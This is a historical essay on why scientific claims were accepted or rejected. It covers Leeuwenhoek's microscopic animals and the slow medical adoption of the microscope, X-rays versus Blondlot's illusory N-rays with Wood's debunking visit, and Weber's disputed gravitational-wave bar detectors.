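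Hooke improved the microscope and the lighting for the second attempt and still saw nothing. The third attempt differed mainly in that more time had passed. Counting back from either meeting gives about 5 or 6 November as the date the pepper went into the water, so Hooke probably examined the same infusion twice. His own account, published in 1678, supports this. After failing, he wondered whether his microscope was too weak, the light unsuitable or the season wrong, or whether Holland produced more such creatures than England. He left the water alone for five or six days, looked again on a warm day, and found "vast multitudes". He thought the animals had most likely not yet been "generated" when he first looked.

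This was nearly right. Microbes multiply by dividing, and even if each divides only once a day, they become 128 times as numerous in a week (2⁷). Leeuwenhoek had already published the clue Hooke needed, a trial in which he added pepper to water on 26 April and saw nothing until 6 May. But he also told Huygens's father that another infusion was full of animals after two days, so Hooke's second attempt was not careless.

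The lens mattered less. The glass that Hooke used on 15 November magnified 100,000 times "in bulk", meaning by volume, so it enlarged widths by the cube root of that, or about 46 times. Through it, the animals looked as big as a mite does to the naked eye. If a mite is half a millimetre long, they were about 11 micrometres long. The Society had therefore confirmed some of Leeuwenhoek's larger creatures, but not his smallest. Hooke later saw far smaller ones using other lenses and lighting.

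Nine named witnesses, including Wren and Grew, saw the animals on 15 November, and the minutes record that there was "no longer any doubt" of the discovery. Confirmation came about eight months after the letter was printed, thirteen and a half months after the date on the manuscript, and a little over three years after Leeuwenhoek's short report of 1674. The Society elected him a Fellow in 1680.

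Translating the letter, waiting for Grew and replacing Oldenburg took up most of the thirteen months. Hooke needed only one month once he started. Leeuwenhoek's secrecy probably added to the delay, since he could have sent a lens or shown Grew what to do, though the most important instruction, to wait longer, was never secret.

### A single votary

In a 1692 lecture, Hooke said that the users of microscopes were "reduced almost to a single votary, which is Mr. Leeuwenhoek", and that other people used them only for amusement. Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Robert Hooke called Leeuwenhoek the microscope's "single votary"* cites the historian Marian Fournier, who found that Leeuwenhoek alone produced about three-quarters of all microscopical work between 1685 and his death in 1723.

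Hooke's explanation, quoted in Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *Hooke*, was that most of the early enthusiasts were gone, and that younger men thought there was nothing left to discover and no money in microscopy. Some people had always found the subject ridiculous. The Museum of the History of Science quotes Thomas Shadwell's comedy *The Virtuoso* (1676), whose hero has spent £2,000 on microscopes to study the eels in vinegar and the mites in cheese.

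The microscope was mostly neglected rather than resisted, and the Royal Society contributed to this neglect for a time. Its journal printed none of Leeuwenhoek's letters between 1685 and 1692. Halley, who had little interest in microscopes, edited the journal for part of that period. Leeuwenhoek published the letters himself in Dutch and Latin. The journal later resumed printing his work and published 112 of his letters in all.

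The instruments discouraged beginners. Leeuwenhoek used a single lens, and a single lens with focal length *f* in millimetres magnifies about

M = 250 ÷ f

times. A power of 250 needs a focal length of 1 millimetre, which a glass bead about 1.3 millimetres wide provides. The observer has to hold the specimen within about a millimetre of the bead and press an eye almost against the other side. Hooke admitted that single lenses gave the clearest view, but complained that they "much strained the sight". Lens on Leeuwenhoek's *As Science Began* calls Leeuwenhoek's microscope a "dead-end design" because it was so hard to make and use.

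Most people preferred the compound microscope, in which an eyepiece magnifies the image formed by a first lens. It was more comfortable to use, but the eyepiece also magnified the first lens's faults. A simple lens focuses blue light nearer than red, which puts coloured fringes around objects. It also focuses light passing through its edge nearer than light passing through its centre, which causes blur. Makers reduced the blur by covering the edge of the lens, but this made the image dimmer and less detailed.

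Leeuwenhoek did nothing to train successors. He dismissed the idea of a school for lens grinding in a letter to the philosopher Leibniz, quoted by Lane. He thought students wanted money or reputation, and that "not one man in a thousand" was capable of such work.

### Discoveries without a use

Poor instruments cannot explain everything, because the Italian anatomist Marcello Malpighi also used single lenses and anatomists accepted his results almost at once. From about 1660 he described the structure of the lungs, kidneys and glands, and the fine vessels that carry blood from arteries to veins. William Harvey had argued in 1628 that blood circulates but had not been able to see these vessels, so Malpighi's discovery supplied the missing connection in a theory that people already cared about.

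*General Anatomy*, an unsigned British review of nine medical books from October 1842, stresses the contrast between Leeuwenhoek and Malpighi. The reviewer thought Leeuwenhoek had made ten times as many anatomical discoveries as Malpighi, yet they "remained unproductive for 150 years". He blamed the decline of microscopy partly on a shortage of good instruments, but more on nobody being able to fit the results, as microscopists interpreted them, into the physiology of the day. He had a motive to stress this, because he was arguing against people who collected facts without theories, but Malpighi's success supports him.

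The microscopic animals in water were especially hard to use. A few people, including the botanist Richard Bradley, suggested that they cause disease, but Leeuwenhoek rejected the idea in 1722. In the 1750s the Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus, who classified thousands of plants and animals, put all the microscopic ones into a single genus, which he called *Chaos*.

False or doubtful reports did further harm. The best known concern the homunculus, a tiny man supposedly curled up inside a sperm. Hartsoeker published a drawing of one in 1694, but presented it as something people might see if they could look inside a sperm, not as something he had seen. In 1699 a French astronomer, François de Plantade, claimed under a false name to have observed one, apparently as a hoax. Other errors were honest, such as those caused by a Dr Monro's lenses, which the 1842 reviewer says "made everything look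 like a set of spirals".

People could also reject a good observation because of the theory attached to it. In the 1770s the English anatomist William Hewson showed that red blood cells are flat, when most people believed they were round. He attached an improbable theory to this finding, and according to the reviewer, people rejected both.

By 1800 many leading anatomists ignored the microscope. Albrecht von Haller, the most influential physiologist of the eighteenth century, had preferred experiments on living animals. In Paris, Xavier Bichat founded the study of tissues, the materials that make up the organs, without using a microscope, as Hektoen International notes. He distinguished tissues by properties such as elasticity and hardness, and left almost all microscopic research out of his system.

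Bichat had some justification for leaving out microscopic observations, since he could not easily tell which were artefacts. Microscopy also later confirmed most of his classification. But he went too far in excluding nearly all of them, because others had repeated and confirmed many of Malpighi's observations.

### The globules

Anatomists began to return to the microscope after about 1816, and many of them found globules. Everard Home, a London surgeon, and the artist Franz Bauer reported that muscle fibres consist of rows of blood globules that have lost their colour. In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards announced that the tissues of every organ and animal he had examined were made of globules 1/300 of a millimetre across. The globules looked like a great discovery, a common building block for all animals. Leeuwenhoek had also seen globules in muscle and brain, and Huygens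 had complained that he turned everything into globules.

Most of these globules were artefacts. A microscope cannot show details closer together than about

d = 0.61 × λ ÷ sin α,

where λ is the wavelength of the light and α is half the angle of the cone of light that the lens collects from the specimen. If the maker covers most of the lens to reduce blur, α may be only 6 degrees. For green light, with a wavelength of 0.55 micrometres, *d* is then 3.2 micrometres. Milne-Edwards's globules measured 3.3. The figure of 6 degrees is only an illustration, but it shows why an old microscope could turn any fine, irregular texture into little balls of about this size. Lens blur and poor focus added bright or dark rings, which made the balls look solid.

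Diffraction had misled Riccioli about the stars in a similar way. The uniform size of the globules Milne-Edwards reported was a warning sign. If globules are the same size in muscle, nerve and skin, and in every kind of animal, the microscope may well be producing them, since it is the only thing all the observations share.

Optics was not the only cause. The 1842 reviewer pointed out that Bauer drew very accurately when he worked for the botanist Robert Brown, and blamed Home's "heedless" preparation of specimens for many of the mistakes. Some globules were real objects, such as fat droplets, blood cells or cell nuclei, which observers mistook for the basic units of every tissue.

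### Lenses without colour

Telescope makers had solved the problem of colour long before. In 1758 John Dollond, a London optician, patented an achromatic lens, which brings two colours to the same focus. It combines a converging lens of crown glass with a weaker diverging lens of flint glass, which spreads colours more than crown glass does.

Let the strength *P* of a lens be one divided by its focal length. The difference between its strength for blue and for red light is P ÷ V, where V is a number that depends on the glass. Two thin lenses in contact have a combined strength P = P₁ + P₂, and their colour errors cancel if

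P₁ ÷ V₁ + P₂ ÷ V₂ = 0.

Solving the two equations gives P₁ = P × V₁ ÷ (V₁ − V₂). Typical values of V are 60 for crown glass and 36 for flint, so the crown lens has to be two and a half times as strong as the pair (P₁ = 2.5P), and the flint lens has a power of P₂ = −1.5P.

Pairing a crown lens with a flint lens to correct colour is easy in a telescope, where the focal length may be a metre. A microscope lens with a focal length of 5 millimetres needs a crown lens of 2 millimetres and a flint lens that fits it exactly, and few craftsmen could make them. Harmanus van Deijl sold achromatic microscopes in Amsterdam from 1807, and in 1824 the Paris optician Charles Chevalier built one to a design by an engineer named Selligue. Selligue's design avoided very small lenses by stacking several weaker pairs. This removed most of the false colour, but the blur from the edges of the lenses could add up,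 and makers could reduce it only by trial and error.

Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who studied optics in his spare time, worked out how to stack the pairs. He found that a suitable achromatic pair has two points on its axis, one near and one far, from which light passes through with almost no blur. He put the specimen at the near point of the front pair and placed the second pair so that the light reaching it seemed to come from the second pair's far point. Each pair then worked under its best conditions, and the maker no longer had to cover the edges. If α rises from 6 to 25 degrees, *d* falls from 3.2 to 0.8 micrometres. Lister published the principle in the *Philosophical Transactions* in 1830.

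Lister had already used an improved microscope to test whether tissues were made of globules. In 1827 he and the physician Thomas Hodgkin reported that muscle consists of fibres with fine stripes across them, and that they could find no globules in muscle, nerves or arteries. In brain tissue they saw small particles of irregular shapes and sizes, which they thought came from the tissue breaking up. They also confirmed that red blood cells are flattened discs, as Hewson had said fifty years earlier. Leeuwenhoek had described the stripes in muscle long before that.

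### From the laboratory to the hospital

Microscopes now improved quickly, and biologists soon had a theory that gave them a reason to use microscopes. In 1838 and 1839 Matthias Schleiden and Theodor Schwann argued that plants and animals are made of cells. In 1841 John Hughes Bennett was teaching a course on microscopic anatomy in Edinburgh and urging medical students to use the microscope.

The 1842 reviewer called Bennett's praise of the microscope unwise and claimed that within a year people had come to doubt a large share of the facts in Bennett's lecture. He also warned that tissues with different functions, such as hair fibres and some muscle fibres, can look alike under a microscope. But he accepted that the microscope had helped diagnose disease in several of Bennett's cases. He worried that doctors would trust the microscope too much, a concern nobody would have had forty years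 earlier.

The microscope became routine in medicine in stages, so the adoption lag has no single end date. It was a normal research tool in anatomy by about 1840. Medical schools and pathologists came to rely on it more in the 1850s, especially after Rudolf Virchow published his lectures on disease in cells in 1858. Hospitals had a strong reason to use it for everyday diagnosis after 1882, when Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. These stages came roughly 165, 180 and 210 years after Leeuwenhoek's work in the 1670s.

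### What caused the long delay

Learned societies caused little of the delay in microscopy. The Royal Society confirmed Leeuwenhoek's observations of microscopic animals, published over a hundred of his letters, and later printed a wine merchant's work that made good microscopes possible. The seven years without Leeuwenhoek's letters were a small part of the delay. Influential people such as Haller and Bichat probably did more harm, since later anatomists followed their example, but microscopy had been declining for decades before either of them.

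Leeuwenhoek's secrecy mattered more in the long run than it had in 1677, because his skill in lighting and handling specimens died with him. But its effect is easy to exaggerate. Robertson reports that the lens in Leeuwenhoek's strongest surviving microscope was shaped in a flame, much as Hooke had described in *Micrographia*. In 1678 Hooke also published his own methods for seeing the microscopic animals, so other people did not need Leeuwenhoek's.

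Bad optics caused much of the delay, especially after 1800, when anatomists wanted to study tissues and the globules misled them. But a slow revival began before Lister's improvements, and Brown did some of the best work of the 1820s with single lenses. Better lenses then sped up the revival.

For most of the eighteenth century, the lack of a use for the results seems to have mattered at least as much. Anyone in 1750 could have followed Hooke's printed instructions, melted a glass bead, and left some peppercorns in water for ten days, but hardly any doctor had a reason to.

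## X-rays and N-rays

Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen, a professor of physics in Würzburg, announced X-rays at the end of December 1895. Doctors were using them within weeks, though they had taken more than 150 years to adopt the microscope for routine use. In 1903 René Blondlot, a professor of physics in Nancy, announced another new form of radiation, which he named N-rays after his city. N-rays do not exist, but many French researchers reported confirming them, and the Académie des sciences in Paris published their papers.

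### Why X-rays convinced people so quickly

Röntgen took a glass tube with most of the air pumped out, covered it with black paper, and sent an electric discharge through it. He reports in *On a New Kind of Rays* that a screen painted with a fluorescent salt lit up as much as two metres away. The rays also passed through a thousand-page book and thick blocks of wood, but 1.5 millimetres of lead stopped nearly all of them. When he held a hand between the tube and the screen, the bones cast a dark shadow.

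Almost any physics laboratory could repeat this, because physicists already used such tubes to study cathode rays, the beams inside them. According to Martins, in *Os “Raios N” de René Blondlot*, Röntgen posted copies of his paper to leading scientists on 1 January 1896. The Austrian newspaper *Die Presse* broke the story on 5 January, according to Nautilus, and the Royal College of Physicians' *The new light* dates the English translation in *Nature* to 23 January. By then physicists in several countries had made X-ray photographs, including Alan Campbell Swinton, an electrical engineer in London. Confirmation therefore took about four weeks.

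Röntgen first judged the effects of X-rays by eye on a fluorescent screen. He then repeated many of the observations with photographic plates, "so as to exclude the danger of error". He photographed a set of weights inside a closed box, a compass in a metal case and the bones of a hand. People who had never seen a discharge tube could look at these pictures, and anyone who suspected an artefact could photograph a closed box with X-rays, then open it and compare its contents with the picture.

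Surgeons soon made the same comparison on patients. In February 1896 John Hall-Edwards, a doctor in Birmingham, took an X-ray photograph that guided a surgeon to a needle in a woman's hand. If the needle in the picture had been an artefact, the surgeon would have cut and found nothing.

Some people doubted the discovery of X-rays at first. Cosmovisions' *A History of Science* says that the news came first as a rumour, "little credited", and only later as a demonstration. On 3 January, someone wrote to Röntgen from Lensfield Cottage in Cambridge, the home of the physicist George Stokes. According to the text on museum-digital, the writer found the paper intensely interesting but did not know what to think of the rays' nature. An article of the period in Tesla Universe's *Newspaper and magazine articles related to Nikola Tesla* argues that Röntgen's rays differed only in degree from those Philipp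 Lenard had already studied.

Most of these doubts were about what X-rays are, and Röntgen could not settle that. He wrongly suggested that they were longitudinal waves in the ether. Physicists agreed that they are electromagnetic waves, like light of very short wavelength, only after Max von Laue and his colleagues diffracted them with crystals in 1912. Physicists had already published more than a thousand papers on X-rays in 1896 alone. Martins writes that nobody later overturned any observation in Röntgen's first paper.

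### The burns

The photographs showed that X-rays exist and reveal bones, but not that they are safe. Doctors and showmen began exposing people to the rays before anyone had tested them for harm. The rays cause no sensation, and burns appear days or weeks later, so a good picture and a comfortable patient seemed to be evidence that the procedure was harmless.

Warnings that X-rays could cause injury came early. In the spring of 1896 John Daniel, a physicist at Vanderbilt University, reported that a colleague had lost a patch of hair three weeks after Daniel X-rayed his head. Late that year the American engineer Elihu Thomson deliberately exposed one of his own fingers, which blistered about a week later. Some doctors still blamed electricity or faulty technique for the injuries. Clarence Dally, who tested X-ray tubes for Thomas Edison, died of cancer in 1904 after surgeons amputated both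 his arms, and Hall-Edwards later lost his left arm.

Accepting X-rays in January 1896 was reasonable, but many operators recklessly held a hand in front of the tube every day to check that it was working. A few weeks of trials on animals would have revealed that X-rays cause burns, though not that they cause cancer, which takes years to develop.

### How Blondlot detected N-rays

Blondlot was a good experimenter. He had measured the speed of radio waves as 298,000 kilometres per second, close to the speed of light, and the Académie had given him prizes in 1893 and 1899. Martins points out that X-rays had set off a search for other invisible radiations. People reported rays from glow-worms, chalk and candle flames, and Henri Becquerel found real ones coming from uranium.

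In early 1903 Blondlot was trying to find out whether X-rays are polarised. His detector was a tiny electric spark, which he thought became brighter when the rays hit it. *"N" Rays* (1905), a translation of his papers, describes how he sent a narrow beam past the spark, too far to one side to affect it, and then put a quartz prism in the beam. The spark seemed to brighten, as if the prism had bent the beam towards it. Röntgen had found that prisms do not noticeably bend X-rays, so Blondlot reasonably concluded that he had found a new kind of radiation, but the brightening was not real.

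He soon reported N-rays from many sources, including gas lamps, the Sun, a bent cane, pebbles that had lain in sunlight, and a steel knife from a grave more than twelve centuries old. He also reported that the rays passed through wood and aluminium but that a thin film of water stopped them.

Blondlot later also used a small flame, or a dab of calcium sulphide that glowed faintly after exposure to light. In every case, an observer in a dark room judged whether a dim light had become slightly brighter. He advised observers to stay passive, keep quiet, avoid tobacco smoke, and "see the source without looking at it", directing their gaze vaguely to one side. He admitted that some people never succeeded.

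In December 1903, Otto Lummer, a physicist in Berlin, explained the brightening without invoking N-rays. The centre of the retina contains mostly cones, while the area around it contains many rods, which respond to much fainter light. If the eye moves slightly in the dark, the image of a faint object can shift from cones to rods, and the object looks brighter. Blondlot's advice to look to one side encourages this shift. An observer who knows when the rays should arrive may also move his eyes at that moment without noticing.

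Blondlot's other rules made a wrong report hard to recognise. He said the effects took time to appear and disappear, so a late report could still count as correct. He also said they reversed when an observer looked at the screen from a steep angle, which is why he thought it "illusory" to try to show them to an audience. In February 1904 he announced a second kind of N-ray that dimmed lights, after which either a brighter or a fainter spark could count as a detection.

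He had already done an experiment that should have worried him. In July 1903 he aimed N-rays at a glowing platinum wire and saw it brighten. He also measured the wire's electrical resistance, which rises with temperature. One degree of warming would have moved his electrometer by 15 divisions, and he could have seen a quarter of a division, so he could detect a rise of

¼ ÷ 15 = 1/60 of a degree.

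The electrometer did not move, though in a separate trial it had responded to changes in the current too small to alter the glow visibly. Blondlot concluded that N-rays brighten a wire without heating it. But a glowing wire's brightness depends on its temperature, so the simpler explanation was that the wire had not brightened.

### Confirmation in France and failure elsewhere

Until November 1903 Blondlot was the only person publishing on N-rays. Then Augustin Charpentier, a professor of medical physics at Nancy, reported that muscles and nerves emit them, and that different parts of the brain emit them during different activities. A Paris professor nominated Charpentier for the 1904 Nobel Prize in medicine for this work, according to the Nobel Prize archive. Jean Becquerel, Henri's son, reported that chloroform reduced the N-rays coming from metals.

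Later accounts often say that about a hundred scientists published 300 papers confirming N-rays. The Spectator's *Science and Accuracy* (1907), relying on a study by the French psychologist Henri Piéron, reports 176 original papers between 1903 and 1906. Martins finds 53 entries on N-rays in the index of the Académie's journal for the first half of 1904, compared with only five papers on radioactivity. He lists 19 authors for the N-ray entries, more than half of which came from people working in Nancy. MIT Libraries' *Year 44* (2011) credits Blondlot with 23 articles. The larger totals may include reviews and papers by critics, but a few people who worked close together did most of the confirming.

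Most physicists elsewhere did not see the effects Blondlot reported. At a meeting in September 1903, four German physicists, including Heinrich Rubens, said they had tried his experiments without success. Rubens had written to Blondlot, who replied with a description of his experimental setup, so missing instructions are unlikely to explain the failure. In England, Campbell Swinton found that a phosphorescent screen does brighten near the body, but because of the body's heat, not N-rays.

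John Burke of the Cavendish Laboratory in Cambridge also failed to detect N-rays, but he was impressed that Blondlot had measured their wavelengths. Three gratings, with 200, 100 and 50 lines per millimetre, had given 0.0081, 0.0080 and 0.0084 micrometres for the same ray. Burke thought such agreement left little doubt that the effect was objective. Although agreement between instruments is usually good evidence, as Hacking argued about microscopes, it was poor evidence here because Blondlot judged the same glowing slit by eye with all three gratings.

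C. Schenck, a Canadian physicist, showed that Blondlot could not have separated the rays as he described. They came through a slit 5 millimetres wide, 140 millimetres from the lamp. Even from a single point in the lamp, the beam would spread over

5 ÷ 140 ≈ 0.036 radians,

or about two degrees. Blondlot claimed to have distinguished beams that differed in direction by only 1.5 degrees. According to Martins, he never replied.

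Blondlot tried to produce a permanent record. N-rays left no mark on a photographic plate, so he photographed the spark, exposing one half of the plate while the rays were on and the other half while a lead screen blocked them. He moved the plate every five seconds until both halves had received the same total exposure time. The half with N-rays came out brighter in all but one of about forty experiments, and he blamed the exception on a badly adjusted spark.

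These photographs look like much better evidence than the visual observations, but the person moving the plate knew which half was supposed to be brighter. If he held it for 5.25 seconds on one side and 4.75 on the other, the first side would get about 11 per cent more light. Blondlot used a metronome, which made large timing errors less likely but could not rule out small ones.

### Wood's visit

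In September 1904 Robert Wood, an American physicist from Johns Hopkins University, visited the laboratory in Nancy. His letter to *Nature*, which Kook Science's *N ray* reprints, is dated 22 September and appeared a week later. The letter does not name Blondlot or Nancy. Wood admitted he had arrived with doubts, but said he had hoped to be convinced.

Wood's hosts began with the spark, using an aluminium lens to concentrate the rays on it. They told him it faded whenever someone put a hand in the way. Wood saw no change, and they said his eyes were not sensitive enough. He then asked them to watch the screen in front of the spark and call out when he put his hand into the beam. They never got it right. While he held his hand still, they reported the screen as alternately bright and dark.

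Next they showed Wood the photographs. He estimated that the spark's brightness varied by 25 per cent, and suspected that the operator unconsciously gave one image a longer exposure.

In the third demonstration, an aluminium prism supposedly spread the rays into a spectrum, and the observer located them by moving a thin line of phosphorescent paint through the beam. Wood's hosts claimed to notice changes when the line moved less than 0.1 millimetres, although the slit was 2 or 3 millimetres wide. When Wood expressed surprise, they called this one of the astonishing properties of the rays. He then found that removing the prism in the dark did not seem to affect where the bright and dark places appeared.

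Wood's removal of the prism is the most famous part of the visit, and later writers have embellished it. In APS's *September 1904*, Wood removes the prism and then asks Blondlot to repeat the observations. Wood himself mentioned the removal in half a sentence and did not say who took the readings.

He then asked the observers whether he had placed the prism with its edge to the left or to the right. Both Blondlot and his assistant were wrong in all three trials, and they said they were tired. People who could see the spectrum should have been right every time. Someone guessing would be wrong all three times with a probability of one in eight, so the result is consistent with guessing.

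The last demonstrations used a large steel file, which was supposed to make luminous spots on a screen clearer when it was brought near them. Wood held the file behind his back and moved it towards the screen and away, and his colleague described the usual changes. In a dimly lit room, his colleague said he could see the hands of a clock only when the file was close to his eyes. Wood secretly replaced the file with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his colleague could see the hands just as well.

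Wood ended by proposing a better test. One experimenter would seal wet paper between two sheets of aluminium and dry paper between two others, so that the screens looked identical, although only the dry one should let N-rays through. An assistant would choose a screen and keep a record, while somebody who did not know the choice took a dozen or more photographs. If the assistant tossed a coin before each of twelve plates, and N-rays did not exist, someone sorting the plates by brightness would match the whole record with a probability of

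(½)¹² = 1/4,096.

Wood's visit was less rigorous than this. He made few trials, nobody else recorded them, and he did not run a blind version of the photographic experiment. Martins argues that the evidence of the time could not prove that N-rays do not exist, and that Blondlot did not make elementary mistakes. The first point is correct, and the second is correct for Blondlot's first few papers. But by September 1904 Blondlot had been publishing on N-rays for eighteen months, good physicists had repeatedly failed to see them, and he had apparently not checked whether his observers could detect the rays without being told when they were on.

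### Trust in Blondlot

In the autumn of 1904 the *Revue scientifique*, a French weekly, asked leading scientists whether N-rays exist. It printed the first answers directly after Kozłowski's *La science au IIe Congrès international de philosophie à Genève* (1904), an unrelated conference report. Marcellin Berthelot, a permanent secretary of the Académie, had done no experiments himself but trusted Blondlot and some very serious people he refused to name. Henri Pellat, a physicist at the Sorbonne, had never managed to see an effect but believed in N-rays because he considered Blondlot incapable of deceiving himself.

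Pellat did think that other people had deceived themselves. His example was a distinguished physicist who kept measuring how far a prism bent the rays after someone had secretly removed the prism. This was evidently the story of Wood's visit to Blondlot. Since Wood had named nobody, Pellat may not have known whom he was criticising.

In December 1904 the Académie gave Blondlot the Prix Leconte, worth 50,000 francs, for his work as a whole, much of which was sound. According to *Rayons N* (1986), it did so somewhat reluctantly. But the award came at the height of the dispute, when readers could easily take it as support for N-rays. *The Spectator* wrongly reported that he had received a gold medal for discovering them, and many later writers repeated something similar.

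Some of the dispute was about national pride. Supporters suggested that only Latin races were sensitive enough to see the effects, and that the senses of the British and Germans had been dulled by fog and beer respectively. But French critics helped to end the affair. Piéron campaigned against N-rays, and the *Revue scientifique* proposed a test in which Blondlot or his assistants would say which sealed boxes contained hardened steel and which contained lead. Blondlot refused, saying the phenomena were "far too delicate". According to Martins, by 1905 the great majority of researchers no longer believed in N-rays.

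### What Blondlot's evidence lacked

Blondlot had photographs as evidence for N-rays, and more than a dozen other researchers published results that supported him. X-rays had the same kinds of evidence, but the two cases differed in what the photographs recorded and how independent the researchers were.

An X-ray plate records a shape, such as a fracture or a coin in a child's throat, even if the operator doesn't know it is there. An extra second of exposure will not create an image of a coin. Blondlot's plates recorded only that one patch of light was brighter than another, a difference that small errors in exposure time could produce.

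Strangers in London and New York also reproduced Röntgen's results using only his paper and their own equipment. Most people who confirmed N-rays knew Blondlot or his colleagues, had learned from them what to look for, and used detectors like his. If someone failed to see the rays, believers could say that the person lacked the right eyes or enough practice. This is the experimenter's regress, which appeared again in the dispute over Joseph Weber's gravitational-wave detectors.

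A blind test, in which the observer does not know the expected answer, avoids this circular argument. The believers choose the observer, the equipment and the conditions, and their observer only has to say when the rays are on. If the observer can't, the believers can't blame the failure on their critics' eyesight.

In 1784 a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin and Antoine Lavoisier, both members of the old Académie, had already tested Franz Mesmer's "animal magnetism" partly by blindfolding the subjects. The subjects reacted when they believed that someone was magnetising them, whether or not anyone was. The Académie could have asked Blondlot for a similar test before it published dozens of papers on his rays, and Wood thought the photographic test would take a day.

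## Gravitational-wave detectors from 1969 to 2016

Wood could test Blondlot's observers because a hand was supposed to block N-rays. Nothing blocks gravitational waves, so physicists cannot compare an exposed detector with a shielded one. In 1969 Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected gravitational waves, and by about 1975 nearly all other physicists had rejected his claim. In February 2016 the team that runs LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory in the United States, announced a detection, and physicists accepted it almost immediately.

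### Weber's bars

Albert Einstein predicted in 1916 that accelerating masses send out waves in the geometry of space, which travel at the speed of light. A wave that passes through an object stretches it in one direction and squeezes it at right angles to that, then does the reverse half a cycle later. Physicists measure its strength as a strain,

h = ΔL ÷ L,

where L is the length of the object and ΔL is the change in length. The expected strains were so small that, according to Bartusiak (2000), in *Bars and Measures*, Weber's colleagues thought detecting one would take a century of experimental work.

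Physics Today's *Weber Reports 1660-Hz Gravitational Waves from Outer Space* describes Weber's detector, an aluminium cylinder 153 centimetres long and 66 across. Weber hung it from a wire in a vacuum chamber. The cylinder's natural frequency is 1,660 hertz, so a gravitational wave of that frequency should make it vibrate. Crystals attached to its surface turned the vibration into a voltage.

Heat kept the bar's atoms moving, so its ends were never quite still. *Gravitational waves*, Logan's 1973 survey of the field, gives their typical thermal movement as 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres, a strain of about 10⁻¹⁶. The events Weber reported had about as much energy as this noise. With one bar he could not have distinguished a wave from a random jolt, so he put a second bar at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, 1,000 kilometres away, and looked for jolts in both at once. In 81 days at the start of 1969,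 he found 17 cases in which both outputs rose above a threshold within 0.44 seconds of each other.

Many scientists were openly sceptical, but Time's *Far-Out Waves* says that Weber won over many of them by reporting 200 more bursts. The next year, according to APS's *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, he announced 311 coincidences in seven months, concentrated towards the centre of the Milky Way. Logan found a serious error in the statistics of the 1969 paper, but a correct analysis still gave more coincidences than expected by chance.

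### Counting chance coincidences

Noise will sometimes make two detectors jump at the same time. Weber estimated how often this happened by shifting one record in time and counting the coincidences again. A gravitational wave crosses 1,000 kilometres in about three milliseconds, so real signals should line up only when both records keep their true times. Any coincidences a computer finds after delaying one record by five seconds are therefore due to chance.

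Weber, Lee and colleagues (1973), in *New Gravitational Radiation Experiments*, divided their data into steps of a tenth of a second and chose a threshold that each detector crossed about 4,000 times a day. A day has 864,000 such steps, so pure chance should produce about

4,000 × 4,000 ÷ 864,000 ≈ 18.5

coincidences a day, or 509 in the 27.5 days of data. The shifted records gave an average of 538, which is close. With no shift, the computer found 731, an excess of 193, or seven a day. A chance count of 538 typically varies by about √538, or 23, so the excess was some eight times the usual variation. Weber's group put it at seven standard deviations.

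The method is good, and Harry Collins's later book *Gravity's Ghost* notes that physicists still estimate their background in a similar way. But the method only rules out chance agreement between independent sources of noise. It gives a false result if something other than a wave makes the records agree at their true times, or if the experimenters choose the threshold after seeing which one works best.

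### How the claim failed

Weber's waves needed an implausibly powerful source. If it was at the centre of the galaxy and radiated equally in all directions, it was turning about 1,000 times the mass of the Sun into gravitational waves every year. Dennis Sciama, George Field and Martin Rees calculated that a steady loss above about 70 solar masses a year would have visible effects on the galaxy, and astronomers saw none. Weber proposed that the source was the ten billion solar masses at the galactic centre, but at that rate they would have run out in ten million years, about a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The objection was strong but not conclusive, since the source might have been closer, short-lived or beamed at the Earth.

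Other groups then built bars and found nothing. Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* (1973) reports no signals in 18 days at IBM, where Richard Garwin and James Levine worked, or in three months at Bell Labs, where Tony Tyson had a much heavier bar. Weber objected that IBM's bar had a tenth the mass of his smallest. Tyson's bar was tuned to 710 hertz, so a defender could suppose that the waves existed only near Weber's 1,660 hertz. A group in Munich and Frascati built near copies of Weber's detectors. In 1974 Weber cited their results as support, but in 1978 the Munich physicists published a final negative result and stressed how similar their experiment was to his.

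The errors in Weber's data analysis did more damage. Garwin described them in a letter of December 1974, printed with Weber's reply in Physics Today's *Detection of gravity waves challenged*. David Douglass of the University of Rochester had found a mistake in the Maryland computer program, which read the data in blocks of 1,000 steps. If the first bar crossed the threshold in the first or last step of a block, the program counted this as coinciding with the second bar's next crossing, whenever that came. A day has 864 blocks and therefore 1,728 such steps, and the bar crossed the threshold in about one step in 216. The mistake would produce

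1,728 ÷ 216 = 8

false coincidences a day, and Weber had reported an excess of seven. Douglass checked a four-day tape and found that the mistake had created nearly all of its "real" events.

Weber's group corrected the program within a week. Weber replied that the corrected tape still showed about eight events a day, and that two other laboratories had made bigger mistakes in analysing it.

Weber had a harder time explaining a comparison with Douglass's bar in Rochester. He had told conferences that coincidences between Maryland and Rochester exceeded chance by 2.6 standard deviations, at the delay he expected from a known difference between the clocks. It later emerged that one laboratory had recorded Eastern Daylight Time and the other Greenwich Mean Time, so the matching events were four hours apart.

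Levine showed how an honest experimenter could produce such results. He took two streams of random numbers, divided them into 40 segments, and allowed three thresholds for each stream. For each segment, he kept the combination of thresholds, out of nine, that gave the most coincidences at zero delay. The combined data had 258 more coincidences than the 1,811 expected by chance, which looks like an excess of six standard deviations. Nobody proved that Weber had done this. But he had published only positive results, and according to Garwin he told a conference that when his group found no excess, "we try harder". In 1976 Weber published data in which an excess appeared at many different thresholds. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that no physicist bothered to answer.

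### Collins and Franklin on the bars

Collins interviewed the physicists during the dispute, which became his main example of the experimenter's regress. Weber criticised all six experiments that had failed to confirm his, and Feiten notes that Weber's critics found fault with five of them. A null result could mean that there were no waves or that the experimenter had built a poor detector. Levine (1973) also allowed that such waves might have been common in 1969 and 1970 but not in 1973.

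Collins thinks the dispute ended because Garwin was the first to say in print, without hedging, that Weber was wrong, and others followed. A physicist from the group Collins calls "Q" told him that an ordinary paper reporting that they had found nothing "would have just sunk without trace".

The critics also calibrated their bars by giving one end a small electrical push of known energy. They persuaded Weber to do the same, and the tests showed that their detectors were at least as sensitive as his to such pushes. Collins argues that Weber could have held out longer by rejecting this test, because a push on one end of a bar differs from a wave that acts on the whole bar, and nobody knew what the real waves were like. Weber did make part of this argument when he admitted that his critics' method of analysis was better at finding short pulses and concluded that the real waves must be longer.

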